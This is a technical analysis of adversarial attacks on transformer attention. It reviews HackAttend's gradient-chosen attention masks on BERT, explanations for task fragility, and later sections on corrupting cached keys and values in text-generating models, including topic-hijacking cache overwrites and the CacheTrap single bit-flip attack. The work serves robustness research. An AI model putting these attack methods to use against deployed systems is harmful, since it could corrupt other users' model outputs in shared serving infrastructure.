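Nearly all the gain over random masks comes from choosing the units by gradient. On SST-2, this raised the number of changed answers from about 5 to about 224.

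Random masks (first column) overturned nearly nine in ten correct answers on HellaSwag, so the attack itself accounts for little of the 99.9% success rate there. Using the gradient added 12 percentage points on HellaSwag, 22 on ReClor and 37 on DREAM. A high attack success rate is usually impressive because random changes of the same size do little. That holds for TextFooler on film reviews, and it clearly holds for HackAttend on SST-2, the task on which HackAttend looks weakest.

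A single random mask is much less harmful than these percentages suggest. If every correct DREAM answer were equally fragile, a success rate of 61.7% after 144 tries would mean that each mask had about a 0.7% chance of changing the answer, and successful attacks would take 61 tries on average. Excluding failed attacks, which used all 144 tries, the actual average was about 34. On HellaSwag the average was 26 tries instead of the expected 48, and on ReClor it was 38 instead of 55. The answers therefore varied in fragility, with some changing after a few random masks and others staying the same through all 144.

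The best evidence that the choice of units matters comes from comparing two experiments that Liong and colleagues report separately. On DREAM, masks of about 6 chosen units succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for random masks of about 565 units. Chosen masks also did better on HellaSwag with 12 units than random ones with 1,191, and on ReClor with 19 units than random ones with 2,123. Ranking units by gradient therefore reduces the size of the mask at least a hundredfold. Liong and colleagues don't report random masks at the two smaller budgets. Comparisons there would probably favour the attack much more than the one at 1%, since six units picked at random from a matrix of several thousand would mostly have weights near zero.

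### Why is sentiment so much harder to attack?

A margin makes the competing explanations easier to compare. Let m be the score the model gives the right answer minus the highest score it gives a wrong one, before the final softmax. A mask that lowers this margin by Δ changes the answer if

$$\Delta > m$$

A task can be easy to attack because masks produce a large Δ or because the model's correct answers have a small m. Liong and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that a sentiment classifier can rely on local keywords, while question answering and story comprehension depend heavily on attention. BERT-base may instead have had low confidence in many of its answers on the multiple-choice tasks, so that almost any disturbance could change them.

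Liong and colleagues support their explanation only with the attack results it is supposed to explain. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) provide some independent evidence in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced each head's attention matrix in a pre-trained model with that head's average over many texts, so that attention no longer depended on the input. They then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's output. With RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT-base, accuracy fell from 91% to 87% on SST-2 (sentiment) and from 78% to 69% on MNLI (inference). So inference does seem to depend more on attention than sentiment classification does.

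However, the difference is modest, and it disappeared when Hassid and colleagues zeroed the attention matrices instead of averaging them. Accuracy then fell by 11 points on SST-2 and 12 on MNLI. They did not test any of HackAttend's three multiple-choice tasks. BERT-base can get most of its ReClor score from the options alone, so it probably does little reasoning over the passage.

Low confidence predicts the order of the results better. The next table lists the tasks by clean accuracy. Its third column gives the share of correct answers that would be lucky guesses if the model either could solve a question or picked an option at random, as the standard correction for guessing assumes.

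| Dataset | Clean accuracy, % | Lucky guesses among correct answers, % | Success of random masks, % | Success at 0.01% budget, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.6 | 51 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| ReClor | 51.8 | 31 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| DREAM | 64.7 | 27 | 61.7 | 72.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | 6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

The less accurate the model, the more easily both random and chosen masks changed its answers. The need for reasoning doesn't seem to be the main factor, because the most fragile task was HellaSwag rather than ReClor, which uses law-school questions. According to Zellers and colleagues, even the best models of 2019 scored below 48% on HellaSwag. However, there are only four tasks, and they also differ in length and number of options. Lucky guesses can't explain all the changed answers either, because random masks overturned far more than the correction for luck accounts for.

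Other kinds of disturbance show the same relationship on a much larger scale. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with the options in different orders, and measured how often each model's choice changed. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between this flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. In about 85% of comparisons within a typical pair, a question whose answer changed had a smaller gap between its two leading options than a question whose answer stayed the same. The paper leaves open whether the model's uncertainty causes the changes.

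Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, is an even closer parallel because it perturbs the model's internals and leaves the text unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that one 4-bit method switched 8% to 16% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right on MMLU, a hard set of exam questions, but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Answers were most likely to change when the top two options had similar probabilities.

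This sort of noise rarely changes a sentiment classifier's decisions. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to 8-bit numbers after fine-tuning on SST-2. Two conversions that kept its accuracy changed 0.26% and 0.67% of its decisions on 1,938 review sentences. When a sentence whose label changed was compared with one whose label didn't, the first had the smaller margin at least 98% of the time. Liong and colleagues' random masks changed 0.6% of correct SST-2 answers, but that was with up to 144 tries per sentence. A random mask in one head must therefore disturb a sentiment model less than rounding all its weights does.

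HackAttend attacks only correct answers, which tend to be the model's more confident ones. In one test by Dutta and colleagues, quantizing a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. On HellaSwag, the same model's average gap between its top two options was 0.112 when it was right and 0.044 when it was wrong. The answers HackAttend attacks are therefore harder to change than a model's answers in general, but random masks still changed most of them.

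Low confidence also predicts the success of a deliberate attack much less well than it predicts the effect of noise. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for the review sentences whose classification TextFooler could flip with only a slight change in meaning. Picking the sentences on which the target model was least confident gave an F1 score of 0.24, while a small network trained on the sentences' internal representations scored 0.46. (F1 combines the share of picks that are right with the share of targets found, and 1 is perfect.) They also ranked sentences by how large a change each of two word-level attacks needed to fool BERT, and the rank correlation between the two attacks was only 0.06. If a small margin were all that made a sentence fragile, roughly the same sentences should have been easy targets for both attacks, although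 part of the disagreement comes from the different substitutes that each attack allows.

Raina and Gales's results also support Liong and colleagues' explanation, though neither paper discusses this. TextFooler fooled BERT on 80.7% of the sentiment sentences that BERT had classified correctly. Replacing a few words can therefore overcome the margins on sentiment, while blocking a few attention links usually doesn't, as one would expect if the classifier relied on keywords. The comparison is rough, because changing several words may disturb the network far more than a nine-unit mask in one head does.

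Low confidence probably accounts for most of the success of random masks, and so for most of the near-perfect success on HellaSwag. It's less clear how much of the remaining gap it explains. The rise in success on SST-2 from 0.6% to 27.4% came from using gradients to choose the right units, not from low confidence, since the sentences and their margins were the same in both experiments.

### How to separate the two explanations

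Liong and colleagues report only whether each attack succeeded. To decide between the explanations, we would need to know the margin before the attack and how each mask changed it, including the masks that failed.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes a similar analysis for quantized reward models, which score the quality of other models' answers. It treats quantization as adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the margin. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability that a comparison flips is

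$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of zero flips half the time, and a margin of 2σ about 2% of the time. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The formula did less well for language models acting as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did, because many flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ.

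For attention masks, the experiment would apply the same set of masks to every example the model answers correctly on all four tasks, for instance one random and one gradient-chosen mask of six units in each head, without stopping at the first success. If SST-2 sentences and DREAM questions that had equal margins beforehand flip equally often, low confidence explains the gap between the tasks. If the DREAM questions still flip more often, the masks are moving their margins further, as Liong and colleagues suppose. The random masks would give σ for each task, and the chosen masks would show how much further than this noise an attacker can move the margins.

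On a four-option question, the attacker can aim for any of three wrong answers and mask any of four sequences, so a fair comparison would mask only the right option's sequence and record the change in that option's score. SST-2 would supply few sentences with small margins, since even a tenth of the 819 correctly classified ones is only about 80, so adding other film reviews would help.

An easier test is to attack better models on the same task. BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-base all have 12 layers of 12 heads, and in tests by Hassid and colleagues, the stronger of these models lost more performance when constant matrices replaced their attention. If dependence on attention makes a model vulnerable, DeBERTa-base fine-tuned on DREAM should be at least as easy to attack as BERT-base. If vulnerability comes from low confidence instead, DeBERTa-base should be harder to attack, provided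 that its higher accuracy comes with larger margins.

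## Why most attention can be removed harmlessly but a chosen few scores cannot

HackAttend can change an answer by blocking a few attention units, yet several 2019 papers found that models lose little when researchers delete most of their attention heads or rearrange their attention weights. Both findings can be true because a model may have much spare attention and still fail when an attacker blocks the most damaging units.

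### Pruning whole heads

Michel and colleagues switched off heads in trained models without retraining and could remove a large percentage of them before performance dropped significantly. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads during training instead. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for the number of open gates, so that training closed the gates the model could do without. On English–Russian translation, this removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the source sentence. It lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, by 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest had consistent and often linguistic roles.

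A theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives one reason why many heads are surplus. If a task depends on F hidden features and the model has H heads, about H − F heads can be removed, leaving one per feature. This result applies to variants of softmax that let a head contribute little when nothing in the input is relevant to it. A model with many spare heads can still work after heavy pruning and yet depend strongly on the few heads that handle the features.

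Removing a head can also do less harm than masking part of it. Suppose an attention row puts half its weight on a token with value 1 and half on a token with value −1. Its output is 0, so removing the head changes nothing. Masking only the first token doubles the weight on the second, and the output becomes −1.

### Average losses and worst cases

Pruning experiments remove one set of heads for a whole test set and report the average change in performance. HackAttend picks a new mask for each question and succeeds if any mask works. Suppose that each of 144 masks overturns 1% of a model's correct answers, so each looks harmless alone. An attacker who tries all 144 on every question overturns only 1% if the masks all affect the same answers, but about 76% if each affects an independent random 1%. Pruning a head may also correct some wrong answers, which offsets the losses in average accuracy,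 whereas HackAttend counts only the losses.

An attacker gains even more by choosing the units within a head. The mask gradients in each row sum to zero, so harmful and helpful units roughly balance. Suppose the effects of blocking single units follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and that these effects add up. Blocking k random units then typically shifts the loss by about s√k in either direction. The most harmful 1% of units have an average effect of 2.67s, all in the same direction. In a head with 10,000 units, blocking 100 random units shifts the loss by about 10s, while blocking the 100 most harmful shifts it by 267s. Real attention is more concentrated than a normal distribution, with most units near zero and a few large ones, which should widen the gap.

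Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a similar gap when they removed parts of a model's parameters. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The model needed 205 on average. Removing random amounts of the other pieces raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then used gradients to search for the most harmful way to remove those same pieces. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 (it is zero when the two are identical), and after 320 steps it was 40.2. The pieces had been trained to withstand this kind of search, so there is little reason to expect a model without such training to do better.

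### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed greatly from a model's own but barely changed its prediction, and found many. They concluded that a model's attention weights often fail to explain its predictions.

The same kind of harmless change exists in a transformer. The earlier row, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on values 1, −1 and 0, has an output of 0.3. Weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7 give the same output, although most of the attention has moved to another token. In a row of 128 tokens, the weights can vary in 127 independent ways, since they must sum to 1. A BERT-base head outputs only 64 numbers per token, so at least 63 independent ways of changing the weights leave the output unchanged. A model can have many harmless changes of the kind Jain and Wallace looked for and also many harmful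 ones of the kind HackAttend looks for.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, so the trained model might never produce the alternative weights by itself. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), such adversarial weights performed less reliably than learned ones in their tests. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction, even if it is not the only one.

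The first objection also applies to HackAttend. Its masks override the computed scores and may create attention patterns that no text would produce. A successful mask proves that someone who controls the mask can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model makes mistakes on ordinary text.

Differences in architecture limit the comparison further. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) points out that Jain and Wallace tested a simple recurrent model. A recurrent network processes text in order and carries information from word to word, so each token's vector already reflects its neighbours before attention averages the vectors. Moving attention weight from one token to the next may therefore lose little information. In BERT, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Every layer uses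 it, and a change in an early layer alters the queries, keys and values of all later layers. The recurrent model's insensitivity is thus weak evidence of how BERT would respond to the same changes in attention.

Later work does support one part of Jain and Wallace's case, that attention weights alone are a poor guide to importance. Serrano and Smith removed tokens and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that they predicted the important tokens better by combining each weight with its gradient than by using the weight alone. The mask gradient also combines weight and gradient.

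*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. Average attention weights would not have revealed which answers were going to break the instruction.

### Routes around a blocked link

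Attention is redundant partly because layers are stacked. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a token's vector keeps information from earlier layers. If a mask stops token C from attending to token A, information from A can still reach C if token B attends to A in one layer and C attends to B in the next.

Attention knockout reveals these indirect routes. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. In all 36 layers, they blocked the links from the final position, where the model produces its answer, to either all the question tokens or all the image tokens. The other tokens could still attend as usual. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 yes/no items, in percentage points.

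| Links cut from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| To the image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| To random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the question came last, the model answered just as well without any direct links to the image. The answers depend on the image, so the information must have arrived through tokens that come after it, such as those of the question. Abhinandan and colleagues give the same explanation for the modest loss from cutting the links to the question, but that result is weaker evidence. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%, and guessing gives about 50%, so the cut removed well over half of the model's gain over chance. The confidence interval for the drop, 2.0 to 9.6 points, includes a fall to chance.

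Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, blocked even more attention. They allowed the last token of a prompt to attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker without content. Their prompts included "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which models often complete with a wrong answer such as "frog". Applying the block from a well-chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B through the last layer raised accuracy on such prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. When they blocked only a few neighbouring layers at a time, accuracy fell sharply for layers around 14, rose for layers around 17, and hardly changed for much later layers.

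On average, 79.5% of the last token's attention already went to the two permitted tokens, so the block removed only about a fifth of it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to heads in the middle and later layers that promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". Removing attention can therefore help a model if the removed part was pushing it toward a wrong answer.

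When a mask blocks attention to some tokens, the model can still get their information through indirect routes. But the mask also gives extra weight to the unblocked tokens, and that can push the prediction the wrong way.

### Which layers are most fragile

HackAttend's successful attacks cluster in layer 12 on every task except SST-2, where Liong and colleagues found about equal numbers in every layer. Wu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern when they had a model learn masks during training that disrupt its own predictions. These masks blocked the largest share of units in the lowest layers, and the share fell almost steadily towards the top.

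| | HackAttend | Masks of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fixed after fine-tuning | Still training against the masks |
| Where each trial masks | One layer's head | All layers at once |
| Limit on size | A percentage of the head's units | A penalty for each blocked unit |
| Layer figures count | Successful attacks | Share of units blocked |
| Highest figures | Layer 12, except on SST-2 | Lowest layers |

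The two figures measure different things. Because every blocked unit adds a penalty, a mask should block a unit only when the expected harm outweighs that penalty. The share of blocked units therefore shows how many units in a layer meet this threshold, while HackAttend needs only a few units whose blocking is very harmful.

This difference matters most in layer 12, where only the classification token's row affects the answer to a classification or multiple-choice task. In a text of 125 tokens, that row holds 0.8% of a head's units. Blocking units in the other rows adds a penalty without any benefit, so the share of units blocked in this layer should be tiny even if the classification token's row is extremely fragile.

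Each unit in that row also lies on an unusually large share of the routes by which information can pass from token to token through 12 layers to the classification token. With n tokens, a link in any of the first 11 layers lies on 1/n² of these routes, while a link into the classification token in layer 12 lies on 1/n of them. For 125 tokens, those shares are 1 in 15,625 and 1 in 125. Routes do not all carry equal amounts of information, but the count shows how a layer can have few units worth blocking and still be easy to attack.

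It does not explain why the share also falls across the lower layers. Wu and colleagues attribute that to information diffusion, in which repeated attention makes the tokens' vectors more alike. The formula for blocking a unit supports this, because a block has little effect when the values in a row are alike. A test on a task that labels every token, such as finding names in a text, would help separate the explanations, because every row in the last layer counts in such a task.

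HackAttend's layer counts are also biased. Because the search stops at the first success, a layer can have many successes just because it was ranked first. On ReClor, attacks that took layers and heads in random order averaged 5.5 masks, so at least 62% of them must have succeeded within 12 masks, one layer's worth of attempts, wherever the search began. Layer 12 therefore can't be the only weak layer on ReClor, and it may not be the weakest.

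A typical successful attack on SST-2 tried about 70 masks, enough to search nearly six layers. The starting order had less influence on this task, which could explain the even counts. Liong and colleagues instead attribute both the even counts and the low success rate on SST-2 to keywords.

The two papers also seem to disagree about which tasks are most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues found that their masks blocked a smaller share of units for sentiment than for reading comprehension or finding names. They infer that hiding a few keywords is enough to cause a misclassification, yet HackAttend worked least well on sentiment. But Wu and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of vulnerability when they compare layers. Reading the task results the same way would make sentiment the least vulnerable, in line with HackAttend.

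So the results do not conflict, but neither shows which layer is the most fragile. An experimenter could find out by applying masks of the same size to each layer in turn, on the same questions and without stopping at the first success. Masks that cover only part of the classification token's row would be especially informative, since HackAttend's 1% budget often covered the whole row.

### No global limit on sensitivity

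A function has a Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021), Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that dot-product self-attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs.

A small example shows why. Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and let each token's query, key and value equal its vector. The first token's scores are all 0, so it attends equally to all three and its output is 0. Now move the first token from 0 to a tiny number ε. Its scores for the other two become εt and −εt, and the output becomes approximately

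$$\frac{1+2t^2}{3}\,\varepsilon$$

The output moves 67 times as far as the input when t = 10 and about 6,667 times as far when t = 100, and this ratio grows without limit as t increases. The input enters both the scores and the values, so large vectors amplify a small change twice.

This result matters for proofs of robustness. If a model's margin is m and the margin has Lipschitz constant L, no input change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. This guarantee requires a finite L. BERT rescales its vectors in every layer, so t cannot grow without bound, and a finite constant exists for the inputs that the model can actually receive. The result therefore does not show that trained models are fragile, but the constant may still be too large to give a useful guarantee.

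Nor does the result explain HackAttend, which leaves the input alone. Let u be the weighted average value of the other tokens in a row. The earlier formula for blocking a token with weight a and value v then simplifies to

$$\text{change in output} = a\,(u-v)$$

The output cannot move further than the distance between u and v. As long as the attacker leaves at least one unit unblocked, the output is still an average of the row's value vectors. A mask is dangerous because of the direction of this limited change and what later layers do with it.

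Differential attention changes the architecture to compute two sets of attention weights and subtract λ times the second from the first, to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this subtraction can make attention more sensitive to its input. When λ is 0.8, its usual starting value, a small input change that moves both sets equally far in the same direction moves their difference only 0.2 times as far, but one that moves them equally far in opposite directions moves it 1.8 times as far.

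Takahashi and colleagues altered pixels to attack image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They did not test a text-only language model or attack the attention mask. In a one-layer classifier for small photographs, attacks that changed pixels by at most 1/255 of the brightness range succeeded 41% of the time when λ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. One-layer models with differential attention resisted these small changes less well than standard ones, but deeper models with differential attention resisted them better. When the changes were four times as large, both kinds of model failed most of the time.

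## What access an attacker needs: words, masks and cached keys

To exploit fragile attention in a deployed model, an attacker needs a way to influence it. Anyone can choose the words of an input, but an ordinary user can't set an attention mask. Models that generate text offer further targets, because the software running them stores keys and values from earlier tokens and sometimes shares them between users.

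| Target | What the attacker observes | What the attacker changes | Could the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Predictions and confidence scores | The input text | Yes |
| Attention mask | Output probabilities and gradients | A separate mask for each head | No |
| Cache, by writing to it | Anything from the architecture alone to the whole cache | Stored keys or values | No |
| Cache, through shared reuse | The model's replies, sometimes gradients from a local copy | Their own requests, whose stored results other users receive | No |

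### Words against masks

TextFooler and BERT-Attack need only a model's predictions and confidence scores, but the words they substitute may alter the meaning. Liong and colleagues give an example from SST-2, the positive review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis". When BERT-Attack replaced "solid" with "hard", BERT's prediction changed to negative. "Solid" is the only word of praise in the review and "hard" isn't praise, so a person who saw only the altered text might not call it positive either. Liong and colleagues, however, treat the two words as synonyms and blame the changed prediction on the model's reliance on matching words.

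This doubt doesn't apply to HackAttend, but the attacker needs the model's gradients and the ability to replace the attention mask inside the running model. Someone with that much control could usually change the model's answer directly, so they would have little reason to use the mask. Liong and colleagues write that their goal is "not to propose a new algorithm for real-world adversarial attacks" but to understand self-attention better.

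### The cost comparison

Liong and colleagues nevertheless compared HackAttend with the two word attacks over the first 100 successes. The table gives the average number of queries, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Dataset | HackAttend | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 13.1 (0.7) | 90.7 (0.9) | 64.3 (0.8) |
| ReClor | 7.3 (0.6) | 170.4 (1.9) | 103.8 (2.0) |
| SST-2 | 67.2 (23.8) | 92.5 (0.4) | 40.0 (1.0) |

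HackAttend and TextFooler can't be compared directly on efficiency, although HackAttend looks far more efficient on the two multiple-choice tasks and far less efficient on SST-2. A single backward pass gives HackAttend gradients that rate every attention unit in the model, whereas a TextFooler query shows only how the model scores one altered text. A fairer comparison would be with a text attack that also uses gradients, such as HotFlip, which Liong and colleagues cite but did not test.

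The query counts also leave things out. HackAttend's 7.3 queries on ReClor can't include the 12 passes needed to rank the layers. With all the omitted runs, the total is at least 32. The word attacks' counts probably do include their ranking, since testing each word of a ReClor question in turn would account for much of the 170.4 or 103.8 queries. On that basis HackAttend's advantage over TextFooler shrinks from a factor of 23 to about 5, and its advantage over BERT-Attack from 14 to about 3. (Liong and colleagues also limited BERT-Attack to ten candidates per word, which keeps its count down.)

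Averaging queries over successful attacks alone makes HackAttend look more efficient than it is on SST-2, where most of its attempts fail. With failed attempts included, it used about 451 queries per success (123.6 per sentence divided by a 27.4% success rate), excluding any ranking.

This may also explain the odd timing. Dividing 23.8 seconds by 67.2 queries gives 0.35 seconds per query, more than four times the figure for ReClor, whose texts are much longer. Dividing by 451 instead gives 0.05 seconds, the same as on DREAM. The reported time may therefore include failed attempts that the query count leaves out.

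HackAttend has one advantage on long texts because it tries at most 144 masks regardless of length, while a word attack has more words to rank as the text grows.

### How cached keys and values affect attention

Liong and colleagues say they did not study text-generating models such as GPT. These models generate one token at a time, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The model computes a query for the newest token and compares it with all the cached keys.

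Suppose an attacker adds a vector δ to one cached key k. The attention score for a query q becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot(k+\delta)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The last term acts like a finite entry in an attention mask. Because it depends on the query, the same altered key can gain attention from one token and lose it from another. Every later token uses the same stored key, so corrupting it disturbs a whole column of attention scores, whereas HackAttend can block attention from a single token to another.

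Altering a cached value does not change that layer's attention scores. If the token has attention weight a and its value changes by Δ, the head's output changes by aΔ. With a mask or an altered key, the output is still an average of the existing values, but a corrupted value can be as large as the number format allows.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, chose to corrupt values because a changed value affects the output directly, while softmax redistributes the effect of a changed key. Corrupting a value leaves the attention scores in the same layer unchanged, but the altered output feeds the layers above, where it changes queries, keys and attention scores.

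### Corrupting keys

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied an attacker who can alter cached keys while a model is running, but not the prompt or the model's parameters. A compromised server or a badly configured shared system might allow this, though they concede that a well-isolated system might not.

They corrupted keys by adding random noise, by setting them to zero, or by rotating them, which changes a key's direction but not its length. Zeroing a key doesn't remove it, although they describe it that way, because the key still has a score of 0 and therefore a positive weight. In the earlier row with scores of 2, 1 and 0, blocking the first token cuts its weight from 0.67 to 0, while zeroing its key cuts the weight only to 0.21. Zeroing the key of a token with a negative score would increase its weight.

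Hossain and colleagues also describe a version that uses gradients to search for the most harmful change, which would be the counterpart of HackAttend. But every method named in their tables is noise, zeroing or rotation, so their experiments resemble random masks more than worst-case ones.

Their mathematical result limits how far a bounded change can move a score. If δ has length at most ε, then

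$$|\text{change in score}| \le \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is correct, but the theorem is about the model's next-token scores, and the proof covers only attention scores. Next-token scores also depend on the cached values and all the later layers. The appendix also allows every key to change by ε but doesn't add up the changes. With 100 altered keys, the vector of score changes can be ten times as long as the limit for a single key.

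The most striking results concern two tasks:

| Task | Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy, % | 91.0 | 69.5 | 23.6% |
| SQuAD | F1 | 77.4 | 7.2 | 90.7% |

In SQuAD, the model marks the part of a passage that answers a question, and F1 measures the overlap with the correct answer. Reading comprehension looks more fragile than sentiment, as it did under HackAttend. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because guessing gets about 50% on SST-2 and close to zero on SQuAD. Relative to guessing, the sentiment classifier lost about half of its advantage.

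Both results used noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, although the description of the experiments lists no value above 0.2. If the components of a query have variance 1, as in the usual argument for dividing by √d, noise of standard deviation σ in a key typically shifts its score by about σ. A shift of 0.2 changes a token's attention weight relative to an unaltered token's by a factor of about 1.2, and a shift of 5 changes it by a factor of about 150. Noise this strong replaces much of the attention pattern with a random one, so the collapse on SQuAD is weak evidence about the effect of small changes.

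Hossain and colleagues don't name the model behind these two headline results. They altered its third layer, which they call mid-level. That would fit DistilBERT, the six-layer model used in their other experiments. DistilBERT reads a whole text at once and has no key-value cache, so they imitated one by corrupting the model's keys. The headline results may therefore not come from a text-generating model.

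GPT-2 Medium, which generates text, was hardly affected. In a test of three layers at three strengths of corruption, its accuracy stayed the same in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, the reported degradation was −0.055, which taken literally means that accuracy improved. For DistilBERT's third layer, one table gives two sets of figures, one between −0.03 and 0.02 and the other between 0.225 and 0.400, with no explanation of the difference.

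The word-prediction results are also hard to interpret, because each of the three cases uses a different model, dataset and type of corruption. Hossain and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved, and put ordinary variation between runs at below 0.05. GPT-2 Small's predictions moved by 0.01, well within that range. GPT-2 Medium's moved by 0.57 when they rotated its keys, which is a substantial effect.

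They also tested systems that look up documents before answering. When they corrupted the keys of the retrieved text, a score for how well the documents supported the answer fell from 0.325 to 0.287. Corruption at other stages had little effect. In two tests of agents, which work through tasks in several steps, the success rate stayed at 33.3% in one and at 0.0%, the lowest possible rate, in the other.

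### The cache defences that Hossain and colleagues tested

One defence periodically clears part of the cache, another randomly hides some cached vectors, and the third averages attention over successive steps to dampen sudden changes. The averaging happens while the model runs and doesn't change its training. Hossain and colleagues tested all three on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases.

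GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-2 7B had 60.0% accuracy in every test, with or without a defence. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so answering "yes" every time would give higher accuracy on the full dataset. The tests also used a different type of corruption for each defence. A third model, Gemma-7B, had 0.0% accuracy in every test, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its output and the labels.

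The results don't support their conclusion that the defences offer limited but meaningful protection, because the corruption did no measurable harm for a defence to prevent. A useful test would start with corruption that lowers accuracy and then measure how much of the lost accuracy each defence restores.

### Replacing part of the model's history

An attacker who can both read and write the cache can replace its contents with coherent material from another text. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025), Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan tried this on four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. While a model was explaining how to make espresso, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of its cache with keys and values from an explanation of the life of a star. They suggest an attacker might get this access where a service saves caches for reuse, or while the data moves between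 hardware devices.

The attack changed the topic in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 it had overwritten every layer. Judging by the number of combinations, 108 runs overwrote every layer, so about 59% of those succeeded. The other 216 runs overwrote only the first or last quarter of the layers, and none of them changed the topic. It is unknown whether overwriting half or three quarters of the layers would be enough.

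Redundancy could explain the failures. When the attacker replaces only some layers, the others still hold keys and values from the espresso text, and the model can recover the topic from them. Even overwriting every layer left the oldest part of the cache intact. In one run, Qwen 3 8B switched to writing about stars after losing 75% of its history, then ended with a table of espresso variables. Ganesh and colleagues infer that the table was determined early in the answer.

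A larger overwrite did not always work better. In otherwise identical runs of the same model, replacing 25% of the history changed the topic only after about 800 more tokens, replacing 50% produced meaningless repetition, and replacing 75% changed the topic at once. The runs used only one pair of topics, so it's impossible to tell how much of this pattern is chance. Replacing the keys changed the attention scores, and replacing the values changed the content the model read. Ganesh and colleagues always replaced both, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

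### Changing a single value

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that flips only one bit, in a cached value of the last input token, so it doesn't directly alter an attention score. The attacker must know the model's architecture, which developers often publish, but doesn't need to know its weights or training data. Al Nahian and colleagues found sensitive positions in a public model and showed that the same positions worked in versions fine-tuned for other tasks.

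They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four classification and question-answering datasets. With the bit flipped, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time, and in most cases 100%. The attack was less effective when it targeted earlier tokens.

Flipping one bit can have a large effect partly because of the number format. In the 16-bit format used in CacheTrap's hardware test, flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a small number by 65,536, turning a stored value of 0.1 into about 6,554. Even if the token's attention weight is only 0.01, the corresponding component of the head's output rises by more than 65. No mask could produce such an output from ordinary values, so CacheTrap's near-perfect success is not evidence that attention scores are fragile.

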